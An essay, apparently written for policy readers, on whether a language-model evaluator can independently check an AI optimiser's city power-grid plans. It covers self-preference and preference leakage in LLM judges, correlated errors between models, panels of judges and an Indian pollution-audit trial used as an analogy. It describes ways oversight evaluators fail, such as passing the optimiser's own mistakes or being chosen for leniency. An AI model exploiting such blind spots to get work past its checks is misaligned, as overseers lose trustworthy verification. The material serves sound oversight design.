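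This should make people slower to say that a model favours itself, but it is less reassuring for a city that wants an independent check. An evaluator's independence depends on where its errors fall, whatever their cause. Suppose a model misjudges how heat affects a battery. It will make that mistake when it writes a plan, and may miss it when it evaluates the plan. Roytburg and colleagues would not count this as self-preference if the model were equally likely to miss the fault in a plan it had not written, but the city's evaluator would still fail where its optimiser fails. The city needs an evaluator that can solve the problems the optimiser's model gets wrong, and hiding who wrote the plan does not provide one.

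Hiding who produced a plan from the evaluator is still worthwhile. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges rate selections instead of written text, so that style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. When the researchers matched selections for quality and labelled them as the judge's own or another's, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the others, whether or not the labels were true. Removing the names of authors and systems from every plan takes the city almost no effort, and the city can later use the same step to test the evaluator.

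#### Relatives that a contract does not reveal

Two components can be related even when they have different names. *Preference leakage* is a judge's bias towards models trained on data generated by the judge or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) defines three relationships that can cause it: the judge and the model that generated the data are the same, one inherits from the other, or both belong to one family. The study found the bias in several models and benchmarks, and describes it as harder to detect than previously known biases of language-model judges.

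A supplier might train a small planning model on thousands of sample plans written by a large commercial model. A city then hires a different firm to evaluate the small model's plans, and that firm uses the same large model as its judge. The contracts list two suppliers and two products, but the optimiser learned what a good plan looks like from the model that now judges its plans.

Choosing an evaluator from a different model family than the optimiser doesn't guarantee independence. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), on preference within model families, cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that merely behaved like them. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, through similar training data or because one learned from another's outputs, and they consider how to measure relatedness an open problem.

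The city should ask both suppliers which base model they use and which models' outputs they trained it on, then choose an evaluator that overlaps as little as possible with the optimiser. Suppliers may refuse to answer or may not know. Requiring little overlap also leaves fewer evaluators to choose from, and those left may judge less well.

A panel can reduce this trade-off. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different families, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or rose, although some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the number of families, so the city should not appoint a poor judge just because it comes from a different family. In the same study, self-preference was much stronger when judges picked the better of two outputs than when they checked requirements separately. Comparing pairs is a good way to learn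 what residents want, as in SEED-SET, but a language-model judge should rate each plan on its own, criterion by criterion.

### Who chooses, pays and checks the evaluator

An evaluator whose model is unrelated to the optimiser's may still give the answer its paymaster wants. The best evidence comes from human auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit, and private firms that the plants chose and paid did most of the audits in question. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors probably skipped many of the readings.

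Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The trial ran for two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work.
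- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning. The researchers call these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the backchecks earned more.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported 7 per cent of readings for particles in boiler smoke as above the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the backcheck readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the backchecks. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

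The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of particle readings under the new system fell just below the limit, against 14 per cent of backchecks.

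Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Capping a few extreme readings lowers this figure to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think that those readings were genuine. The reductions came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

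The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them worked. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor whose work is not checked can take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency still attracts clients if they choose their own auditors.

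Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The regulator later adopted much of the design. Its 2015 guidelines require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, from 3ie, which supported the study, adds that the scheme has a predetermined fee and expert rechecks.

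#### What carries over to software

The supplier of a software evaluator is paid, and somebody chooses the evaluator's version, instructions and pass mark. If the optimiser's team makes those choices, it can end up selecting a lenient evaluator without meaning to, because it may sincerely believe that it is only replacing ones that were too harsh. In the first example, the winning plan is truly worth 50 points and the pass mark is 60. An independent evaluator passes it about one time in six. If the team tries five such evaluators with unrelated errors and keeps the most favourable, the plan has a 58 per cent chance of passing.

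To prevent this, the council's audit office could choose the evaluator at random from several qualified ones before the optimiser produces any plans. It could pay for the evaluation from its own budget, with a fee that does not depend on the verdict, and have people recheck a random sample of the ratings. This would require paying for staff who understand the evaluator well enough to manage it, and a small city may have to share them with its neighbours.

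Accountants have a checklist for other relationships that can bias a judgement. *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, names five threats that accountants must identify and evaluate. *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, a page for students from Acowtancy, defines several of them. The last column of this table applies the threats to the city.

| Threat | Meaning for an accountant | Possible form in the city's system |
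|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences the accountant's judgement | The evaluator's supplier also sells batteries |
| Self-review | The accountant relies on earlier work by the same person or firm without properly questioning it | The model that drafted a plan also rates it |
| Advocacy | The accountant promotes a client's position so strongly that objectivity suffers | The evaluator's instructions tell it to help the plan win approval |
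| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic | Years of adjustment to one optimiser's plans have made the evaluator lenient towards them |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from judging objectively | The last contractor to reject a plan lost its contract |

IFAC requires accountants to ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would find each threat acceptable. The city could put that question to a real outsider, such as an engineer the residents' groups nominate. The checklist will not reveal an honest mistake that both components have inherited, because it covers relationships between people and organisations, not the content of their data.

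### Evidence that has not passed through the optimiser

The backchecks in Gujarat exposed false reports because the college staff took their own samples. The auditors' reports put 93 per cent of the particle readings within the limit, so staff who had only read those reports would have had little reason to object. Likewise, an evaluator that receives only the optimiser's summary, forecasts and simulation results can check whether the stated results satisfy the criteria but not whether those results are true.

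Suppose the optimiser reports that a plan will keep a cooling centre running for four hours. Its simulator divides a battery's 400 kilowatt-hours by the centre's usual demand of 100 kilowatts. In a heatwave, though, the air conditioning raises demand to 125 kilowatts, and the hot battery delivers only 320 kilowatt-hours. The centre will lose power after about two and a half hours. If the criterion requires three hours, an evaluator that relies on the simulator will pass the plan however carefully it reasons about the needs of frail residents. (These figures are invented.)

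**Separate evidence** means the evaluator gets its facts from a source that the optimiser's team did not prepare. In the example, the health department's meters would show how much power the centre used during the last heatwave. Two databases that look separate may copy from the same survey, so the city has to trace important inputs back to the original measurement. It cannot duplicate every source, since it probably has only one map of the grid and one census. It should begin with the inputs that would change a verdict if they were wrong, and check a sample of those. Gujarat's backchecks covered only a fifth of readings.

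**A separate outcome model** predicts what a plan will do without using the optimiser's simulator. It can be much simpler, such as a calculation based on records of how long each district lost power in past summers. When the two predictions differ, the city should find out why before it does anything else. Averaging predictions of four hours and two and a half would give just over three, which would wrongly pass the plan. A separate model takes money to build and maintain, and a crude one will raise false alarms. A separate model also offers little protection if the same engineers build it on the same assumptions.

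**Withholding the optimiser's arguments** is intended to keep the evaluator from treating a persuasive explanation as evidence. The support for this is indirect. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges of answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge, writing and other subjects. Every judge overestimated the share of correct answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Under ordinary prompting, a model's ability to answer a question was only weakly related to its ability to judge somebody else's answer. Lin and colleagues attribute this weak relationship mainly to the judges' sensitivity to the answer they were judging. When a judge answered first and used its own answer as a reference, the correlation between the two abilities rose by 0.35 on average.

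A similar order would suit the city. The evaluator first receives only the plan's sites, equipment and cost, and writes down what it expects to happen in each district. It then reads the optimiser's explanation and records any change of view and the reason for it. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on plans for a public decision.

The second reading matters because explanations can contain facts, such as a landowner's refusal to sell a site, and because Drexler's advice to distrust a poorly explained plan only works if somebody reads the explanation. The procedure takes longer, and it will not help if the evaluator runs on the optimiser's own model, because that model's first answer is likely to repeat the plan's mistake.

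### When both components measure the wrong thing

To check whether the auditors were telling the truth, the college staff in Gujarat rightly measured the same pollutants, at the same points and by the same methods. But a plant that released some other harmful chemical would have looked clean to both groups. Separate data cannot correct a faulty measure, because both sets of data will be misleading in the same way.

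Suppose the city measures the harm of an outage by the amount of electricity people lose. The eastern district has 2,000 small flats that use half a kilowatt each, and the western district has 500 large houses that use 3 kilowatts each. The city can afford backup power for only one district. An hour's outage deprives the east of 1,000 kilowatt-hours and the west of 1,500, so the optimiser gives the backup power to the west. An evaluator that uses the same measure of harm will approve this plan, even if it has its own perfectly accurate meters, although the plan leaves four times as many homes without power.

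Better data can even make the agreement less informative. Suppose the shared measure's errors in valuing plans have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each component adds its own independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The components' total errors then correlate at 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. If better data reduces the standard deviation of each component's own error to 2 points, the correlation rises to 100 / (100 + 4) = 0.96, because almost all the remaining error is shared. Checking the components against that measure would not reveal the shared error, because both would appear nearly perfect.

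Direct evidence on shared measures in pairs of optimisers and evaluators is hard to find. The closest evidence concerns language models that check their own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of ten models to produce something that met a given criterion, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether its output met that criterion. They compared how often each model's judgement agreed with its output and how often the model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

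The models with more consistent answers also repeated more of the mistakes. After adjusting for performance on medical exam questions, a consistency score 0.1 higher (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was associated with about 12 per cent higher odds of repeating a mistake. Much of this link came from one test of whether a model would endorse an answer whose supporting reasons were incomplete. The same gap appears in medical triage when a model gives broadly sensible advice but omits the signs that call for emergency care. In the city, the optimiser and the evaluator might both treat "has a battery" as "is protected" and agree on every plan.

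The study is good evidence against treating agreement as a sign of safety, but it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. The pattern held across the ten models but not across topics within one model, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they cannot fully separate consistency from a general tendency to say yes.

The evaluator should use a different measure of the same value criterion from the one the optimiser uses. For "protect the under-served districts first", the optimiser might use electricity supplied, while the evaluator counts homes without power and residents who depend on medical equipment. The city can then look for plans that the two measures rank differently and ask residents which plan would protect them better. Searching for these plans is useful because they show where a measure is failing, and a random selection may contain very few of them.

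This takes more work than collecting the same number twice. The new measure will have its own faults, and when the two measures conflict, the council has to decide which better represents what it meant.

### Is one language model judging another circular?

Some critics think that no choice of model can solve the problem. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that when one language model judges another, the justification is circular because of how such systems work. *Semantic laundering* is their name for what happens when a weakly supported claim passes through a trusted part of a system and comes out with the standing of an observation, although nobody has added any evidence. On the grid, it would happen like this:

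1. A language model writes that plan B protects the eastern district.
2. The system sends this claim to a tool called "risk expert", which is a second language model.
3. The tool replies that the claim is correct.
4. The system stores the reply among its observations, alongside the meter readings.
5. The claim now counts as well supported, and the council reads that an expert tool has confirmed it.

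Romanchuk and Bondar's argument assumes that the system treats the outputs of models and tools as interchangeable statements, accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets statements from language models influence how much standing other statements receive. They conclude that statements of one kind are then used to certify each other, and that a stronger second model would not help because it would still produce statements, not observations. They present this as a matter of logic that needs no experiment.

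They are right about step 4. The second model did not observe the eastern district, and a record that files its output with the meter readings will mislead anyone who later tries to trace the decision. Their remedy, which is sensible and fairly easy to apply, is to sort tools into *observers*, such as sensors and database queries, *computations*, which transform observations by fixed rules, and *generators*, such as language models, whose output may never count as an observation. The city's evaluator can label every statement in its report the same way. A result from the grid simulator would count as a computation only to the extent that its inputs are observations, so the label should also name any forecast it uses.

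The wider conclusion does not follow. Romanchuk and Bondar infer that the same *process* produced two statements because the statements are of the same *type*. Two engineers' opinions are also of the same type, but the second opinion is not circular if the second engineer would notice mistakes that the first makes. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their theorem to systems that do not distinguish between kinds of tool, although their abstract makes a broader claim.

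In experiments on programming tasks, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge but also the one that most favoured its own failed code. Its judgements therefore partly reflected whether the code worked and partly depended on who had written it. This is hard to explain if every such judgement is simply circular.

An evaluator can depend on the optimiser to a greater or lesser degree, and the degree matters. Suppose 80 per cent of the plans the optimiser recommends would protect the eastern district, and the evaluator passes 90 per cent of those. How much its approval should raise our confidence in a plan depends on how often it also passes plans that would not protect the district.

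| Share of bad plans that the evaluator passes | Chance that an approved plan is good |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 80% |

In the last row, the evaluator passes bad plans as readily as good ones, so its approval leaves the council at the 80 per cent it started with. Romanchuk and Bondar describe this situation. An evaluator that shares its model, data and measure with the optimiser may come close to it, while one that shares none of them could be near the top of the table. The city can't tell which row applies from the system's design. It has to test the evaluator on plans whose real effects it already knows from outage records or field tests, so the chain of judgements has to end in observation.

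## Measuring how often both parts make the same mistake

The city can count the plans that both components get wrong and compare that count with the number expected by chance. This comparison helps show how well the evaluator checks plans that the optimiser has misjudged, which the evaluator's overall accuracy doesn't show.

### Counting joint misses

The test has four steps:

1. Collect plans that violate a value criterion, each with an answer the city trusts. The answer might come from outage records, a field test or engineers who use data that neither component has seen.
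2. Run both components on every plan without giving them the answers. The optimiser errs if it scores a violating plan as compliant, and the evaluator errs if it passes the plan.
3. Count each component's errors, and the plans on which both err.
4. Multiply the two error rates. The result is the share of joint misses to expect if the components err independently.

Suppose the city collects 100 violating plans. The optimiser misjudges 20 of them and the evaluator misses 10. Independence predicts 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 joint misses, but the city finds 8:

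| | Evaluator catches the violation | Evaluator misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser judges the plan correctly | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Optimiser misjudges the plan | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The evaluator catches 90 per cent of all violations but misses 40 per cent of those that the optimiser misjudged. The 40 per cent miss rate matters more, because an optimiser will normally not propose a plan that it recognises as a violation.

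Write p₁ and p₂ for the two error rates and ρ for the error correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate of joint misses as:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. In the example, the joint rate is 0.08, so ρ = (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.5.

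A correlation of 0.5 is worse than it seems, because it is three quarters of the maximum possible with these error rates. The joint misses cannot outnumber the evaluator's 10 misses, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.67. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a share of its maximum.

If the components give scores instead of verdicts, the city can subtract each plan's true value from both scores and correlate the differences. The result is the error correlation in the earlier examples of inflated scores.

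### Which plans to test, and how many

The violating plans should come from the optimiser itself rather than from other people. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can catch random errors very well and still pass many of the errors that its own generator tends to make. Using the optimiser's plans takes more work, because outage records cover only plans that somebody built, and engineers have to work out what the others would have done.

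Acceptable plans need a separate table, which shows how often both components wrongly reject the same plan. Mixing acceptable and unacceptable plans in one table can make unrelated errors look correlated. For example, if two evaluators each approve 90 per cent of plans at random, independently of each other, each will be wrong about roughly 90 of 100 unacceptable plans and 10 of 100 acceptable ones. Over all 200 plans, their errors correlate at about 0.64.

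Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested 28 language models on four kinds of approval task, such as checking programs and checking claims against evidence. They measured the correlation between models' errors separately for good and bad cases, and found that it could differ between the two for the same pair of models. An evaluator might therefore share few of the optimiser's mistakes on good plans but many on bad ones.

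A small test can show that a problem exists without showing how large it is. If the components in the example were independent, 8 or more joint misses would occur in about one in 40,000 such tests, so chance is not a serious explanation. But 4 or more, when 2 are expected, would occur in about one in nine. With only 20 optimiser mistakes, the evaluator's true miss rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent. To measure a miss rate of 40 per cent to within 10 points either way, the city needs about 92 optimiser mistakes. If the optimiser misjudges a fifth of violating plans, the city would have to collect about 460 violating plans.

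#### Shared error or general leniency?

An evaluator may miss the optimiser's mistakes simply because it passes nearly everything. The city can distinguish this from shared error by also testing the evaluator on comparable mistakes from other sources.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in six open-weight models that answered questions about medical images. When asked to check their own wrong answers, the models accepted 71 per cent of them on average. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70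 to 90 per cent of its own.

Jin and colleagues also asked the models to answer again without seeing their first answers. In 79 per cent of cases, the models repeated the original error or gave a compatible answer. Withholding the optimiser's arguments is therefore no substitute for using a different model.

A component's most confident errors deserve particular attention. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with specialised scoring models. On one scoring model's most confident errors, the judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96 per cent. The rate expected from their answers on other cases with the same criterion and correct answer was only 50 per cent. An optimiser puts forward the plans it scores most highly, so a city that tests a random sample of the optimiser's mistakes may underestimate how often the evaluator shares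 them.

### Accuracy or independence?

The trade-off between accuracy and independence applies to pass-or-fail verdicts as well as to scores. Here are four evaluators that the city might consider, each tested on the same 100 violating plans, of which the optimiser misjudges 20:

| Violations the evaluator misses | Error correlation with the optimiser | Joint misses | Share of the optimiser's mistakes that it misses |
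|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 40% |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 25% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 42% |

An evaluator that misses 25 violations leaves 5 joint misses if its errors are independent of the optimiser's, compared with 8 for one that misses only 10 but has an error correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.2 would remove the weaker evaluator's advantage, so the city would have to establish that this evaluator's errors are close to independent. The weaker evaluator may also reject more good plans.

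In practice, changing the evaluator's model usually lowers the correlation by much less than 0.5. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims and compared the models in pairs. They took verdicts both from the models' text and from *probes*, simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, this share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

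The formula shows why the gain was so small. If two components each miss 20 of 100 violations, the number that both miss is 4 + 16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 prevents 1.6 of these joint misses. That benefit would disappear if the evaluator missed 26 violations instead of 20.

Better accuracy had a larger effect. At matched rates of answering "true", both models in a pair accepted the same false claim in 13.3 per cent of cases when the researchers used the models' text answers, and in 9.1 per cent when they used the first type of probe. The probes made fewer errors than the text answers, but their errors were at least as correlated. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims and took the text answers as they were.

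The city should therefore choose between evaluators by counting their joint misses with the optimiser and the good plans they reject. Choosing by accuracy alone could give it the evaluator with 8 joint misses, and choosing by correlation alone could give it one that misses almost everything, as long as its misses are independent of the optimiser's.

### A precedent in software

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Its promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

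*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs to the same specification for deciding when to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone.

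Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers said it tested one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. A second version can still be useful if that hypothesis is false, as a recent repetition of the experiment shows.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents from several developers. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs drew a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared across programming languages and agents.

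Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single programs to an average of 131. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed. The others failed on about 416 cases each, which suggests that at least two members usually had the same fault. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reported a similar result on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the reliability improvement that independent failures would give, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all three.

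### How alike are language models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models, the most of any study. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

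Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. Replacing both the optimiser's and the evaluator's models with more accurate ones could therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

Kim and colleagues' measure does not suit a simple check for violations, where the only possible error is to pass a bad plan. Two evaluators that are both wrong about a plan then always agree, whether or not they have anything in common. The city needs to know how often both are wrong, which the count of joint misses shows.

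#### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a similarity measure that discounts the agreement two accurate models reach by both being right. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, and calculate it as follows:

1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add the products. The average over all questions is the *observed agreement*, the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities.
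2. Work out the *chance agreement* of two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.
3. CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A CAPA of zero means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. For example, suppose two models are each right on 90 per cent of four-option questions and are always certain of their answers. If they were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 0.3 per cent, so they would agree on 81.3 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 92 per cent, CAPA is (0.92 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.57.

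Using probabilities helps when a model is unsure. An evaluator that gives a plan a 51 per cent chance of being acceptable differs very little from one that gives it 49 per cent, although their yes-or-no verdicts are opposite. When both components give firm yes-or-no verdicts, CAPA is equal to an older measure called *error consistency*. The components agree on 86 of the city's 100 violating plans and would be expected to agree on 74 by chance, so their error consistency is 0.46, close to the error correlation of 0.5.

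Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes more similar to each other's, as Kim and colleagues also found.

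#### Newer models

These studies used models that developers have since replaced. Goel and colleagues' judges came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 generations. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions whose answers a program can check. In a group of 15 models, the average error correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of mostly easy questions and 0.38 on a harder set, so newer models evidently still do not make errors independently.

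Averages hide large differences between tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model in forecasting events correlated at 0.74. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), models from the same two developers performed best on a set of 62 tasks, and their deviations from the expected answers correlated at only 0.12. The studies used different measures, and perhaps different versions of the models, so the size of the difference is only approximate. Even so, a supplier who reports that two models are independent needs to specify the task on which they were compared.

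The type of correlation also matters. Li and Hai report *tetrachoric* correlations, which estimate how closely two judges' underlying scores move together when only their yes-or-no verdicts are visible. These are usually higher than correlations between the errors themselves. In the example of the 100 plans, an error correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a tetrachoric correlation of about 0.8. A city that compared its error correlation of 0.5 with Li and Hai's average of about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families would wrongly conclude that its components were more independent than usual.

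### How many judges is a panel worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses shared error as a number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ̄, the number of *effective votes* is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)

This has the same form as Arbuzov's rule for judges with correlated biases. Kohli applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was *natural language inference*, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people.

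The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number of effective votes above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time. Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and their majority was right about 94 per cent of the time.

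Unanimous verdicts were much weaker evidence than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs of sentences and were wrong on 9 per cent of them, compared with the roughly 0.02 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Every judge was wrong on 51 pairs.

Changing how the votes were combined did little to help, and no weighting can recover the right answer when every judge gives the wrong one. One established method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, scored 70.7 per cent, slightly worse than a simple majority. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised the score to 72.2 per cent. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A third method, which chooses weights to cancel correlated errors, closed 21 per cent of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority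 on another.

Other obvious remedies also failed. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93. Repeating one model is probably the least useful option. When Li and Hai ran the same model several times, its verdicts were usually nearly identical, and taking the majority of three runs hardly reduced its errors.

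A panel with few effective votes may still be worth having. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, 21 judge configurations gave about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat each individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. A panel probably helps most when no member is much better than the others. But to find the best member, the city needs the same trusted answers that it needs to measure correlation.

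Effective votes also describe only the overlap among the judges. A panel whose members differ could still pass the mistakes the optimiser makes most often. The city should treat the panel's final verdict as a single evaluator's and count how often the panel and the optimiser make the same mistake.

#### What pairs of judges do not show

If the city uses three evaluators, it should count the plans that all three miss, because the counts for each pair don't determine that number. Suppose each evaluator misses 20 of 100 plans that contain violations, and each pair shares 4 misses, as expected if their errors were independent. All three might miss the same 4 plans, or there might be no plan that all three miss.

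Chen found that all 67 models in the full pool failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on the correlation between each pair predicted 2.3 per cent. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could lie between 3 and 8 per cent, but even 3 per cent is above the prediction.

### Do these figures apply to ethical judgement?

Kohli's figure of 2.18 votes is not a suitable estimate for the city's evaluators because their task is different. Deciding whether one sentence implies another takes a few seconds and needs no outside facts, while judging a plan involves forecasts, several value criteria and knowledge of the districts. The need for outside facts could make the evaluators' errors less alike, especially if they draw on different records. The training developers give them in what counts as acceptable could make their errors more alike.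 Kohli also notes that correlation may differ when judges evaluate open-ended work.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models on 500 short moral questions, such as whether an action is wrong or an excuse reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88 to 89 per cent of questions, and pairs of them matched each other on 91 per cent. The study did not test complete decision-support systems.

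Those averages give a rough estimate of how often two models both depart from the majority. Each question has two possible answers, so when both depart, they must give the same answer. A typical pair does this on about 7 per cent of questions, compared with the 1.3 per cent expected if they departed independently. The correlation is about 0.56, higher than in Kohli's study. This is weak evidence about plans for a power grid, because it comes from only three models and short questions, but it gives no reason to expect more independence in ethics.

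The models' reasons were also more like one another than like people's. On questions about wrong actions, annotators chose from ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The average overlap between the principles chosen, where 1 means identical choices, was 0.69 among the three models, 0.42 among people and 0.35 between people and all the models in the study. An evaluator that reaches the same verdicts as residents for different reasons may disagree with them on a new kind of plan, so a low count of shared mistakes on old plans may not hold for new ones.

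#### When people disagree about the answer

Machidon and colleagues treat the human majority view as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth. A model that departs from it might be wrong, or might match a reasonable minority view. The same problem arises when residents call a plan unfair and the market operator finds it acceptable, because there is no agreed answer for identifying either component's mistakes.

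The city can start with undisputed violations, such as a plan that cuts a district's backup power below the council-approved minimum. For contested criteria, it can repeat the count using each group's answers. Suppose both components miss the same 3 violations when the market operator's answers are used, and the same 9 when the residents' are used. The evaluator is then a reasonable check on what the operator cares about but a poor one on what residents care about, and averaging the two counts would hide this difference.

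Even factual answers in the key can be wrong, which makes the components look more alike than they are. If the key wrongly lists 3 good plans as violations and both components rightly pass them, the city will count 3 joint misses that never happened. Engineers should re-examine every joint miss and a random sample of the other plans, because correcting only the joint misses would make the components look more independent than they are.

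*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that their errors on the same questions correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme answers. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by about 5 per cent, so errors in the answer key do not explain the general pattern.

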